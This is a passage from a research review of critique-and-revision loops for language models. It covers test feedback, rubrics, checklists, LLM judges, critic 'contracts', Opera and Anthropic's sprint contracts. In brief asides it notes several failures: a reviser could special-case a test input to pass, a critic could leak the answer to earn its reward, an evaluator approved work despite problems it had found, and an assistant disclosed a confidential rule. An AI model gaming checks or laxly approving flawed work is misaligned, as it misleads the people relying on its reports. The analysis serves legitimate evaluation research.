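| Drafting and revising, no critic | 35.6 | 40.0 | 22.6 | 26.7 |
| WebLoop | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |

Meng and colleagues argue that the learned critique improves results more than a second pass alone, since WebLoop's final scores are higher than those of the version without a critic. But on WebGen-Bench, 11.6 points of its 12.2-point lead are already present in the first drafts, before any critique. Revision then adds 4.7 points with a critique and 4.1 without one. On WebRISE, it adds 2.4 points with a critique and 4.4 without. Better drafts leave less to repair, so these differences may understate the critique's effect. Still, the main benefit seems to come from training. The same model fills every role, so learning to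 find faults may have taught it to avoid them when drafting.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* tested the effect of observations more directly. In one part of the study, the author ran each program under review on the examples in its programming task. The six reviewers then received the returned value, the expected value and whether they matched, along with the longer prompt, which asks for an explanation and a fix.

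Both kinds of error became slightly less common. False rejection fell from 16.0% by 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.7), and false acceptance fell from 0.8% by 0.5 points (0.1 to 0.8). The drop in false acceptance is large relative to its starting rate, but it comes from only 22 verdicts that changed from accept to reject and 5 that changed the other way.

The benefit for correct programs is doubtful. With the evidence, reviewers made a net 39 fewer rejections among about 2,500 verdicts. After the author excluded programs later found to be defective, the reduction was only 0.4 points (roughly 8 rejections), with an interval that includes zero. By this rough arithmetic, about 30 of the 39 withdrawn rejections concerned programs with real defects that the examples had not triggered. The passing examples may have led the reviewers to drop valid objections.

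Results for two stronger models were no better. With the evidence, Qwen 3.7 Plus's false rejection rate did not change, while Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 2.4 percentage points more of the correct programs. Some of the Claude answers came through different software, and without them the increase was 1.3 points and could be due to chance.

More decisive evidence had a much larger effect. Guo and colleagues had six models review patches that GPT-5.4 wrote for real software issues. They compared official test results with organised but unchecked notes about what a patch might be missing. In a set of 32 patches, GPT-4.1 with the notes rejected 91% of the defective ones but also 86% of the acceptable ones. On 122 other patches, official test results led five of the six reviewers to reject more of the defective patches and fewer of the acceptable ones, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B made no mistakes.

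The same tests defined which patches were correct, so a reviewer only had to read the test result correctly, yet four of the six reviewers still made errors. Guo and colleagues present this as an upper limit, since a deployed system would not have the official tests. Their practical version, which uses screened generated tests and static analysis, caught 76% of defective GPT-5.4 patches but rejected 66% of acceptable ones. Most of these false rejections came from cases that the automatic checks left for the reviewing model to resolve.

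### When observations mislead

A weak test can make wrong code look correct. One issue in Guo and colleagues' collection was a request that Django, a web framework, reject any value other than True or False in a certain kind of database query. The agent added a check that the value was in the list (True, False), along with a test of its own. But Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the new code still accepts 1. A critic that relied on a test that doesn't include that input would miss the error.

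Partial evidence is also easy to misread when the work is unfinished. Suppose an agent is renaming a function that ten files use, and a critic runs the tests after the fifth file. They fail because the other files still use the old name. The critic would be right at that moment to say that the change broke the program, but reverting it would undo good work. A critic can also make the opposite error and approve unfinished work because the tests pass, when nobody has yet written tests for the new feature. Gou and colleagues, Stechly and colleagues, and Meng and colleagues all checked complete outputs, so their results do not measure these mistakes. A critic can make fewer of them by recording which steps remain and repeating the check once those steps are done.

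A model that receives accurate tool output about finished work may still misdiagnose the problem. Tayal and colleagues identify this as the main way that critique with tools fails. In the self-repair study, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations of failing programs were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 that people wrote. People said they were unsure in 7 explanations, while GPT-4 never did. A reviser that receives a confident but wrong explanation has little reason to look for another cause.

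WebLoop provides a similar example, although its critic works from source code and requirements instead of test results. Two critiques of the same petition page correctly reported that signing did not work, and both earned a D of 0.75. One attributed the fault to code that confused opening the petition with signing it, and the other to the way a dialog box closed. The reviser carried out both suggestions, but only the first fixed the page. Rerunning the original check after a revision catches a wrong diagnosis like this, because the symptom is still there.

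### Verdicts, diagnostics and explanations

An observation can help by providing a pass/fail verdict, which shows which outputs to leave alone and when to stop revising. Diagnostics, such as a failing input, show what went wrong, and the critic may also explain why.

The verdict alone often improves results considerably. In the CRITIC experiments with ChatGPT on SVAMP, the interpreter raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the first answers, and knowing which answers were wrong added another 5.7. Chen and colleagues used complete tests to separate the effect of verdicts from that of diagnostics. In some runs, the model was told only that its program had failed, while in others it was also shown the failing input with the expected and actual outputs. After two rounds, the verdict alone produced 56% to 71% of the gain from the full details for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on extended versions of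 HumanEval and MBPP. Part of that gain may come from trying again.

The experiment with human explanations shows that verbal feedback can also improve repair. With the same failing programs and repair model, replacing GPT-4's explanations with human ones raised the success rate by 19.3 points. Weak diagnosis therefore accounted for much of the limit on GPT-4's self-repair.

Whether detailed feedback helps more than another attempt depends on what the model lacks. In graph colouring, GPT-4 already had all the information it needed, and fresh attempts did as well as detailed feedback. On factual questions, however, more attempts cannot supply a fact the model does not know. Gou and colleagues compared revision based on search results with fresh answers, using the correct answers to guide both methods. Revision scored 3.3 to 4.5 points higher on exact match on average, although ChatGPT did slightly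 better with fresh answers on TriviaQA, one of the three question sets.

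## Critique based on stated success criteria

A critic can read an output correctly and still give unhelpful advice, because it may lack the graders' criteria. In one task that Yen and colleagues used, a model reviews a podcast for ethical problems. The rubric requires the review to flag content with serious problems but not to rewrite it. A careful critic without the rubric might well recommend adding rewrites, which many editors would welcome, but a reviser that added them would fail the requirement.

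A critic that reads only the prompt and the code can't infer some requirements, however capable it is. For example, in 15 of the 100 programming tasks that Yen and colleagues started with, the tests call a function by a name that the prompt never gives.

### Pass@K and Seq@K

Yen and colleagues measured how much difference the critic's information makes. They compare two scores, both of which count a task as solved if any of up to K attempts passes the verifier. *Pass@K* uses independent attempts. *Seq@K* gives the model feedback after each failure and shows it all its earlier attempts. With f for the feedback, attempt t is

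Pass@K: yₜ = G(x)

Seq@K: yₜ = G(x, y₁, f₁, …, yₜ₋₁, fₜ₋₁)

Each score is the probability that at least one attempt passes, averaged over the tasks. For K = 1, the two scores are the same apart from random variation. For larger K, a Seq@K score depends on the kind of feedback, so it is hard to interpret unless the researchers also state what feedback the model received.

Across 26 model-benchmark pairs, models that gained more from extra independent attempts did not tend to gain more from feedback. The rank correlation between the gains from four more independent attempts and from four rounds of feedback was −0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.47 to 0.31). A developer choosing a model for a critique loop may therefore get a different result depending on which ability the trial measures. On HumanEval Pro, a set of two-part programming problems, the model chosen by Pass@5 (independent attempts)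 on ten trial tasks later solved 70.8% of new tasks with test feedback. The model chosen by Seq@3 (successive attempts with feedback) solved 96.8%, and the trial cost slightly less.

### What the critic knows about the grading

The central experiment uses domain-reasoning tasks from the CLBench benchmark. A language model grades each answer against a rubric with many requirements, and the answer passes only if it meets all of them. Five models had up to five attempts at each of 30 tasks under four conditions. For each task, Yen and colleagues compared the first attempt with the attempt that met the most requirements. They calculated the share of initially failed requirements that the best attempt met and the share of initially met requirements that it failed.

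| What the model received after a failure | Failed requirements repaired | Met requirements broken |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (independent retries) | 36.5% | 2.2% |
| A bare failure verdict | 34.4% | 1.8% |
| Comments from a critic without the rubric | 36.8% | 2.9% |
| Comments from a critic with the rubric | 73.8% | 2.1% |

Independent retries repaired more than a third of the failed requirements because the calculation uses the best of several attempts, and some do better by luck. The critic without the rubric beat independent retries by only 0.3 points, and its effect varied between models. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 30.8% without feedback and 42.0% with the critic's comments, but Opus 4.7 fell from 37.2% to 26.0%. With only 30 tasks per model, some of this variation is probably noise. The critic with the rubric helped every model, raising repair rates to between 69.8% and 77.1%.

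This large improvement in meeting individual requirements led to a smaller improvement in completing whole tasks. With a critic that had the rubric, the five models solved 27% to 50% of the tasks within five attempts, compared with 3% to 13% for independent retries. A task fails if any requirement is unmet, and a revision that fixes one requirement can break another.

### Where a bare verdict helps

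A bare verdict did much better in programming. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within five attempts on HumanEval Pro and a similar set, MBPP Pro, excluding the 15 tasks with the naming defect. The test details show what the code returned and what it should have returned for one or two of the failed calls.

| Benchmark | Model | Independent retries | Bare verdict | Test details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
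| MBPP Pro | Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 80.7 | 98.5 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 | 62.2 | 97.8 |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3 | 58.5 | 77.0 |
| | Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2 | 48.1 | 67.4 |
| HumanEval Pro | Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| | Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

Sonnet 4.6 gained 17 and 26 points when told only that its code had failed. Yen and colleagues suggest that the model can work out why. A programming prompt usually states what the code must do, so a strong model can recheck its code against the prompt. On the domain-reasoning tasks, a failure verdict doesn't show which of the many requirements the answer missed, or that a particular point was required.

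Gemini 3 Flash was the only model tested in both experiments. The bare verdict raised its programming scores by 8 to 10 points, but on the domain-reasoning tasks the model repaired slightly fewer requirements with the verdict than without it. This suggests that the verdict's effect depends on the kind of task as well as the model.

The further gain from test details is harder to interpret because a failed test can help a model find a mistake but can also reveal a requirement that the prompt left out. Yen and colleagues checked only for unnamed functions and note that other defects may remain in the tasks.

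### Checklists as feedback

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) found a similar contrast on 1,000 problems from eleven fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes/no questions, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 answers "yes" to all of them. Models wrote an answer and could then revise it up to four times. In *self-refinement*, the prompt only gave them the choice to improve the answer or stop. In *guided refinement*, the prompt listed the checklist items the previous answer had failed, rewritten as instructions ("The response should…").

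For two models, Lee and colleagues added a condition that showed the whole checklist but not which items had failed. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | Self-refinement | Whole checklist | Failed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | – | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | – | 98.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |
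| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | – | 30.1 |

The checklist accounts for most of the early improvement. After one revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 70.7% of the time when given the whole checklist and 76.4% when given the failed items, while Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better with the whole checklist (45.0% against 43.2%). Identifying the failed items mattered more in later rounds, perhaps because models wrongly judged those items as already met. Llama 3.1 8B still failed most problems when the feedback named exactly what was missing, so a weak reviser limits how much good criteria can help.

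These models are well behind the late-2026 frontier, and newer ones may need less guidance. The guided scores may also be too high, because GPT-4.1 both chose the feedback and graded the result. Its verdicts matched human judgements 90% of the time. When GPT-4.1 wrongly accepts an item, the model being tested gets no feedback on it, so the error can remain in the final answer.

### Critiques as training data

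Criteria can also improve critiques that are used only to train an agent. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had an expert model, Gemma 4 31B, review each step an agent took. When the expert found a mistake, it wrote a short critique and the corrected action, and the researchers fine-tuned the agent to produce both. After training, the agent works without a critic.

One set of tasks came from τ²-Bench, in which an agent serves airline and retail customers under a written company policy. The expert had privileged information that the agent lacked (the reference actions, the evaluation criteria and the customer's hidden goals) and detailed instructions on what counts as a mistake. Zeng and colleagues removed the privileged information, the instructions or both, and had the expert review the same recorded runs again. The table shows success rates on new tasks after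 training.

| What the expert received | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged information, detailed instructions | 46.6% | 52.1% | 60.3% |
| Privileged information, minimal instructions | 40.1% | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| Detailed instructions only | 34.2% | 44.7% | 57.7% |
| Minimal instructions only | 32.9% | 43.3% | 57.2% |
| Agent before training | 24.5% | 42.4% | 47.8% |

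When the instructions were detailed, removing the expert's privileged information lowered success by 7.5 points on average. Simplifying the instructions while keeping the information lowered it by only 2.7 points, and most of that loss came from Gemma 4 E2B, the weakest agent. The expert's knowledge of what the task required therefore mattered more than detailed advice on how to review.

The expert always had the company policy, so every condition included some stated criteria. This may be one reason training still helped without the privileged information. The experiment also removed the evaluation criteria and the reference actions together, so it cannot show whether the expert needed to know the requirements or the solution.

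### Passing on the answer

A critic that has seen the rubric or a reference solution may pass the answer to the reviser. If it does, the revision succeeds because the reviser copied the answer, and a critic deployed without the rubric or solution could not achieve the same result.

How serious this is depends on whether the comment names an unmet requirement, suggests the key idea or states the solution. One way to recognise a requirement is to ask whether the person who set the task could have written the comment without solving the task first. For example, they could have written "Give a source for every statistic" but not "the answer is 3/10".

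The checklists from Lee and colleagues contain comments of every kind. One item for a statistics problem requires a specific counterexample to each false claim, without revealing which claims are false. For a programming puzzle about the running time of the fastest possible interpreter for a toy language, one item requires the program to examine only the second character of each statement, which is the main trick. For a biology question about which three of eight groups are consistent, one item lists them as "1, 4, and 8", so a model that receives it as feedback only has to copy the numbers. Language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so the near-perfect guided scores are probably higher than requirements alone would produce.

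The experiment by Yen and colleagues is better evidence that naming requirements can be enough. For three of the five models, the critic with the rubric asked questions instead of giving instructions. These models repaired 70% to 75% of their failed requirements, nearly matching the two models that received explicit instructions (76% and 77%). The critic without the rubric also asked questions, so the form of the comments doesn't explain its poor result.

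In a separate run on the podcast task, the critic asked which elements were too serious for "script-ready replacement lines". The question reveals the rule against rewriting serious problems, but the reviser still has to find the passages it applies to. Other questions may reveal more, and the experiment did not measure how often they did.

For some tasks the distinction does not hold. If graders mark an exam essay on whether it raises certain issues, a critique that names a missing issue supplies much of the answer.

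Researchers often try to prevent leaks by hiding the final answer. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) defines leakage as any explicit statement of the correct answer and masks such statements before the model sees the feedback. *Feedback Friction* (2025) also forbids the final answer but allows detailed solution steps. This is weak protection because a model given every step may only need to finish a calculation.

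Another approach is to vary what the critic knows. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) gave a teacher model no answer, the final answer or the full solution, and had another model check its comments for leaked answers. On mathematics and linguistics problems, teachers without the answer leaked less. They can still work out an answer and reveal it, but a deployed critic could do the same, so these leaks do not make the experiment unrealistic.

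Zeng and colleagues largely avoid the problem because they test the agents on new tasks, where the answers to the training tasks are of little direct use. They also trained some agents only on critiques of their mistakes and others only on the corrected actions. The critiques worked better in all eight comparisons, by 5.0 points on average, although one gain of 17.7 points accounts for much of that. For the online shopping tasks, they told the expert to justify each critique from what the agent could see. The expert could point out that a product did not come in the requested size, for example, but not that it was the wrong product according to the reference. This rule would also suit critics that comment on live outputs. It matters most when training rewards a critic for successful revisions, because the critic can earn that reward by writing out the solution.

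### Using criteria in deployment

The results with a rubric apply when a user or company can say what a good output must contain, but in that case the developer could also give the criteria to the generator at the start. In the experiments of Yen and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, the models wrote their first drafts without the rubric, so it is unclear how much the critique would add if the generator had it too. In the constrained-generation task from 2023, a fuller first prompt eliminated the benefit of self-correction. A separate critic may still catch requirements that the generator overlooks in a long list, but that needs to be tested separately.

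When nobody has stated the criteria, the relevant comparison is the critic without the rubric, which did no better than chance. The results from Zeng and colleagues are more encouraging for this case. After training, their agents need no criteria beyond the policy or request they already have, although the developer still needs training tasks with known criteria.

A developer can ask users for their criteria, or have the generator and critic agree on some before the work begins. Experts often struggle to list their criteria but can easily comment on a draft. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives a rubric from experts' past comments. A model drafts the rubric and uses it to predict an expert's comment on a marked passage. A second model compares the prediction with the expert's actual comment, and the system rewrites the criteria that led to poor predictions.

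Across nine tasks, the average score for these predictions rose from 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric to 4.93 with the refined one. But on the two tasks that used comments from real reviews, the score rose only from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays and from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals. The gain for research proposals was smaller than the variation between runs without a rubric. In the other seven tasks, the comments came from existing rubrics, which should make a rubric easier to recover. Yoshida and colleagues also found that the refined rubrics improved later revisions.

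### Errors in checking against criteria

In most loops, a language model still has to judge whether an output meets each criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on this step. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, contains 2,458 cases, each with an output, one criterion and a human verdict. The outputs are research reports of about 7,100 tokens and records of coding agents' work that average 49,400 tokens.

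Each judge's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria it accepts and the share of unmet criteria it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7%, and the best judge of coding records, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%. Human annotators averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding records, so the strongest models were about as accurate as people.

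Small error rates add up over a long rubric. Suppose an output meets all ten of its criteria, and a judge checks each one with 94.7% accuracy. If the errors are independent, the judge wrongly fails at least one criterion in 42% of cases. At 89.4% accuracy, the figure is 67%.

Peng and colleagues found that judges make two common mistakes. They sometimes accept partial evidence as enough and miss a real failure. In one case, the criterion was that an assistant should not disclose its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to reveal a password-like key but told the user about the confidential rule behind the refusal, and the judge wrongly accepted the reply because the key stayed secret. Judges also add conditions that the criterion doesn't contain, such as particular wording, which produces false alarms. A written criterion therefore makes invented requirements less likely but doesn't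 eliminate them.

Accuracy also depends on how a system runs the checks. When Peng and colleagues asked for verdicts on four or five criteria in one call, every judge they tested became less accurate on coding records, often by more than ten points. The effect on research reports was small and mixed. Taking a majority vote over three to five verdicts from the same judge gave most of the possible gain from voting, but it could not correct errors the judge makes every time, which can be a large share of the remaining errors. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts over eight runs agreed on 97.2% of criteria, so voting could change few verdicts.

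A second model may help more, because the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. When two judges disagree on a criterion, a system could send it to a third judge or to a person.

### Criteria that omit what matters

A judge that makes no mistakes can still approve a poor output if the rubric is incomplete. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving models feedback on only half the checklist. The models fixed most of the problems the feedback covered but few of the others.

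The usual checks on a rubric can catch a bad item, but they can't show that an important one is missing. Lee and colleagues, for example, removed items that the reference answer failed, and experts judged 96.1% of a sample of items appropriate.

Making a rubric easy to check can also leave gaps in it. Peng and colleagues dropped about 6% of the criteria in their sources because annotators could not apply them consistently. A criterion requiring the "most up-to-date" information, for example, has no definite answer unless it specifies a date or source. They also excluded criteria that depend on personal preference. That is sensible for a benchmark, but the user may still care about those qualities. To find omissions, a team can have people who have not seen the rubric judge some of the outputs that pass it, then add a criterion when the same fault keeps appearing.

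## Contracts that limit what a critic may say

A critic with accurate test results and a complete rubric can still interrupt at a bad moment, surround its one useful comment with remarks on style, or ask for a rewrite when a one-line change would do. An operational contract restricts these choices through conditions that the developer sets before the run. The critic still has to find the fault, but its comment reaches the reviser only if it meets those conditions.

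### The clauses

A full contract has seven clauses, each aimed at a particular failure.

| Clause | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| When the critic may speak | Feedback that comes too late, or that condemns a half-finished step |
| Which types of issue it may raise | Style drift and invented requirements |
| What evidence a complaint needs | False alarms and vague advice |
| How large a correction it may request | Rewrites that break working parts |
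| A fixed test of resolution | Complaints that never end, or that end because the reviser changed something |
| Exclusions | Several complaints about one fault, and comments outside the task |
| The right to say nothing | Complaints made only to fill the reply |

A stricter version of the clause on issue types admits only complaints that would change the official score.

Few systems use every clause. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) gives its critic a written brief and a copy of the agent's environment. The critic must check the live state of the apps before judging, and it may read but not change anything. It then gives a verdict of correct or incorrect and, if incorrect, adds a single block of code as a better next step. These rules cover the evidence the critic must use, how much it can request, and its right to approve. But the brief also includes the question "What's the problem with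 the trajectory above?", which presupposes a fault and may make approval less likely.

Developers also disagree about how specific a request should be. The critic in *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) looks for errors from a predefined list and gives evidence for each, but it can give only one or two general sentences of guidance, because a coding agent may be unable to carry out complicated instructions in a few steps. The critic in Opera, the system from Mei and colleagues, must instead name the location and the exact change.

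The evidence clause has some indirect support. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), coding agents made an unnecessary edit after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. When the agents first recorded which claims about their code they had tested, they could respond to a complaint by asking for a failing case, and the share fell to between 23% and 50%. If the critic has to supply a failing case from the start, the agent doesn't need to ask for one, and the critic will sometimes discover that none exists.

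### A contract for the median function

For the median function from the first section, a developer could give the critic these instructions:

> Review the function when the generator submits it and after each revision. Report only a call on a non-empty list of numbers that crashes or returns a wrong value. Give the call, its result, the expected value and the definition or requirement that the expected value follows from. Report one fault at a time, and ask for the smallest change that would correct it. List the calls and results that will show the fault is gone, and do not change this list later. Do not comment on names, docstrings, formatting, speed or inputs that the request does not cover. If you find no faulty call, reply "No issue found".

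The comment about docstrings and edge cases is now inadmissible, because it names no failing call. The useful complaint becomes longer but easier to check:

> `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` returned 3 instead of 2.5. For an even-length list, the function should return the mean of the two middle values. The fault is fixed when `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` returns 2.5, `median([9, 1, 5, 3])` returns 4 and `median([3, 1, 2])` still returns 2.

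If the original call were the only test, a reviser could pass by adding a special case for [1, 2, 3, 4]. The extra call on [9, 1, 5, 3] rules that out, and the extra call on [3, 1, 2] checks that lists of odd length still work after the repair.

The contract also has a drawback. The function still crashes on an empty list, but the critic isn't allowed to mention it because the request doesn't specify what should happen in that case. A developer who cares about empty lists has to add that requirement to the request.

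### How Opera works

Opera (Mei et al., September 2026) adapts its contracts from design by contract, a software-engineering method in which programmers specify what each routine requires and what it guarantees. Opera has a separate contract for each of nine types of issue, which it calls *operators*. The operators follow the stages of a repair.

| Stage | Issues the critic may raise |
|---|---|
| Search | The agent has not found the code it needs to change; it is working on the wrong code |
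| View | It keeps rereading code when the fix is already clear; it has misread a tool's output |
| Edit | A change violates a requirement; changes are missing or unrelated to the task; the program's logic is faulty |
| Test | The agent lacks evidence that it needs for its next decision |
| Submit | It claims to be done without enough evidence |

When the critic finds an issue, Opera opens a *note*, which holds the diagnosis, the current guidance and a fixed criterion for resolution. Only one note can be open at a time. The system runs between the agent and its model, and its only means of influence is to insert a message into the agent's context. One cycle goes as follows:

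1. A review starts every five turns (every ten on longer tasks). It also starts at once if the agent repeats a command three times, fails three commands in a row, takes six actions without a successful edit or tries to finish.
2. The critic reads the task, the run so far, the open note and the history of earlier notes.
3. If the critic judges that the open note's criterion is met, a *release audit* checks the evidence. A requirement about behaviour needs the result of a run, while a visible edit is enough for a static one. If the note passes, Opera closes it and removes its message from the agent's context.
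4. The critic either lets the agent continue or proposes one issue under one operator. A proposal cites evidence and gives the location, the current behaviour, the smallest necessary change and a way to check it.
5. Simple rules discard a proposal that refers to hidden tests, repeats a suggestion from the last six turns or raises a new issue while a note is open.
6. In an *admission audit*, a separate call to the critic's model checks whether the evidence supports the diagnosis, whether the correction is necessary and whether the proposed check could settle the matter. The audit can accept or reject the proposal but not rewrite it.
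7. The agent receives the accepted note as one message. If it was trying to finish, the message takes the place of that attempt.
8. Later reviews may improve the guidance but not change the criterion. Opera tracks *adherence*, whether the agent attempted the correction, separately from *resolution*, whether the problem is gone.

One of the published runs shows why the last step needs both measures. The agent was writing a function for an email program. The function should return a built-in mailbox's ID unchanged and return "custom" for any label the user had created. The program stored each built-in ID, such as "0", under a name, such as INBOX. The agent's code compared the input with the names instead of the IDs, so it could never recognise a built-in mailbox. In its note, the critic set the criterion that the function should return "0" for "0" and "custom" for a user's label.

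The agent rewrote the comparison, which counts as adherence. It then tested the new logic on a separate copy of the list instead of calling the function. The critic kept the note open and asked for a direct call. The call printed the two expected values, and the release audit closed the note. The agent then solved the task, which it had failed in all three runs without a critic.

Opera's critic receives only the commands and outputs in the agent's own record. It runs nothing itself, so it must request any new observation from the agent. This keeps the system simple, but the critic cannot check independently whether the agent ran a suitable test.

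### How much Opera's rules contribute

Mei and colleagues compared Opera with four other critics. SWE-PRM checks recent steps against a list of twelve common inefficiencies. SWE-Search scores the agent's last action and comments on it. LLM-as-verifier gives the solution a score from 1 to 20, and Agentic Rubrics scores it against up to eight requirements written for the task. The agent was Qwen3.8-27B, and every critic used GPT-5.6-Sol. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 command-line tasks), part of SWE-Bench Pro (100 repairs to existing software) and DeepSWE (113 long engineering tasks). The last four rows show Opera with and without some of its parts.

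| Critic | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 75.3 | 32.4 |
| SWE-PRM | 68.9 | 77.7 | 36.6 |
| SWE-Search | 70.0 | 77.3 | 38.6 |
| LLM-as-verifier | 71.2 | 78.7 | 38.9 |
| Agentic Rubrics | 71.9 | 78.3 | 39.5 |
| Opera without audits | 68.5 | 78.3 | 36.9 |
| Opera, Edit operators only | 71.9 | 79.0 | 40.1 |
| Opera, all other operators only | 70.2 | 78.3 | 39.5 |
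| Opera, complete | 73.8 | 79.3 | 41.3 |

Opera leads the next-best critic by 1.9, 0.6 and 1.8 points, or about two tasks at most on each benchmark. Results varied more than that between runs, with standard deviations of 2.3 to 3.5 points for Opera. The other critics were also at a disadvantage because LLM-as-verifier and Agentic Rubrics were meant to choose among finished solutions, and SWE-Search to guide a search over many branches. The table is reasonable evidence that a strong critic helps this agent, but weak evidence that Opera is the best critic.

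The audits have a clearer effect. Without them, Opera delivered every note the critic proposed and accepted every claim that a problem was solved. Its gain on Terminal-Bench fell from 7.9 to 2.6 points, below all four other critics. On DeepSWE the gain fell by about half, and on SWE-Bench Pro the difference was within the noise. Without the audits, the typed operators, review schedule and persistent notes therefore did no better than ordinary critics.

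The audits use the same model as the critic, so they add no knowledge. They may help because judging one specific complaint is easier than finding a fault in a long record. Or any method of cutting the number of notes might have helped, since unneeded interventions raise the disruption rate. An experiment that rejected an equal number of notes at random could separate these explanations. Mei and colleagues also removed both audits together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

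The choice of operators mattered less. About 80% of the notes for this agent used the three Edit operators, yet the six others alone achieved between 54% and 80% of the full gain. Mei and colleagues suggest that the critic can often raise the same problem under a different heading. They did not test a critic that kept the audits and notes but had no operators, so their results don't show that typed issues help. They also did not separately test the limit of one open note or the fixed criterion.

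Other data from the runs support specific requests from the critic. For all four agents tested, runs in which the critic's first note concerned an edit succeeded more often than expected without a critic. When the first note concerned misread tool output, runs did slightly worse than expected for three of the four agents. Correcting an agent's reading of an error does not tell it what to change. These results show only an association, because the critic chose the type of note based on the trouble the agent was having.

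#### Self-critique

The agent's own model can also serve as Opera's critic. On DeepSWE, this raised the success rates of Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 6.2 points each. Mei and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from the procedure, since the critic has no knowledge that the agent lacks. They acknowledge that self-critique uses extra compute and that they did not give the baseline the same amount, so resampling might account for part of the gain.

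The procedure was not enough for a weak agent. On the two benchmarks where Qwen3.5-9B could solve any tasks, it gained at most 2.7 points from its own critiques, compared with at least 12.4 from GPT-5.6's.

The rules also blocked more proposals when the critic was weaker. Most of GPT-5.6's proposals reached the agent, but only about a third from self-critics did. Simple rules discarded nearly half of the self-critics' proposals before the audit, most often because the critic raised a new issue instead of following up its open note. Claude's proposals were rejected mainly because they referred to evaluation material the agent could not access.

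#### Rescues and regressions

Mei and colleagues also looked at tasks that an agent either never or always solved without the critic. Among runs that received notes, stronger agents had more rescues in the first group but also more regressions in the second. The weakest agents had few of either. This may be because stronger agents act on feedback more readily, whether it is right or wrong. If so, false alarms would do more harm as agents improve, which would make the evidence clause and the critic's option to stay silent more important.

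Both rates probably include some luck. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail three runs in a row about half the time, so another run without a critic would also solve some of these tasks. Similarly, some regressions would occur without a critic. The same caveat applies to the five runs that Mei and colleagues describe in detail, all of which succeeded on tasks that the agent had failed three times without the critic.

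### Agreeing on "done" before the work starts

In Opera, the test for whether a problem is resolved exists only after the critic has found the problem. The generator and critic can instead agree on the tests before any work begins. In March 2026, Anthropic published an engineer's account of a system that does this for whole web applications. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a specification. A generator then builds the application in *sprints*, one feature at a time, and an evaluator tests each sprint.

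Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a *sprint contract*. The specification is deliberately general so that a wrong technical detail in it does not spread through the whole program. The contract adds the testable detail. For a program that lets users make retro video games, one sprint's contract had 27 criteria for the level editor alone.

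The evaluator clicks through the running application in a browser and checks the server and database. It reports any behaviour that departs from the contract and grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives the details.

The engineer compared the system with a single agent given the same request. The single agent produced a game maker whose characters did not respond to the controls. The full system's version was playable, though one level had a wall too high to jump over. The full system cost more than 20 times as much. It also had a planner, which expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints, so the comparison doesn't show how much the contracts or the evaluator contributed.

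Written criteria did not make the evaluator strict. In early runs, it found real problems, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious paths. The engineer read its logs for judgements that differed from their own and revised the prompt to correct them. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this, and the evaluator still missed bugs in deeply nested features.

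The evaluator's value also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the applications were close to the limit of what the generator could build alone, and the evaluator caught significant problems throughout the build. Claude Opus 4.6 could do more without help, so the engineer removed the sprints and had the evaluator test the application only at the end. The evaluator was now an unnecessary expense for tasks the new model handled reliably, but it still helped with harder parts. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

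These are one practitioner's observations from a few runs, judged largely by eye. *Multi-Paradigm Agent Interaction in Practice* (2026) reports a small test of such negotiations on five tasks. The generator and reviewer agreed in the first round on three of them. On a blog post, they agreed in the second round, after the reviewer noticed that the plan left out a step for making charts. On a Vue dashboard (a web page of charts and controls), they had not agreed after three rounds, and the system went ahead with the generator's plan. The test scored only the plans, not the finished work, so it does not show that agreement leads to better results.

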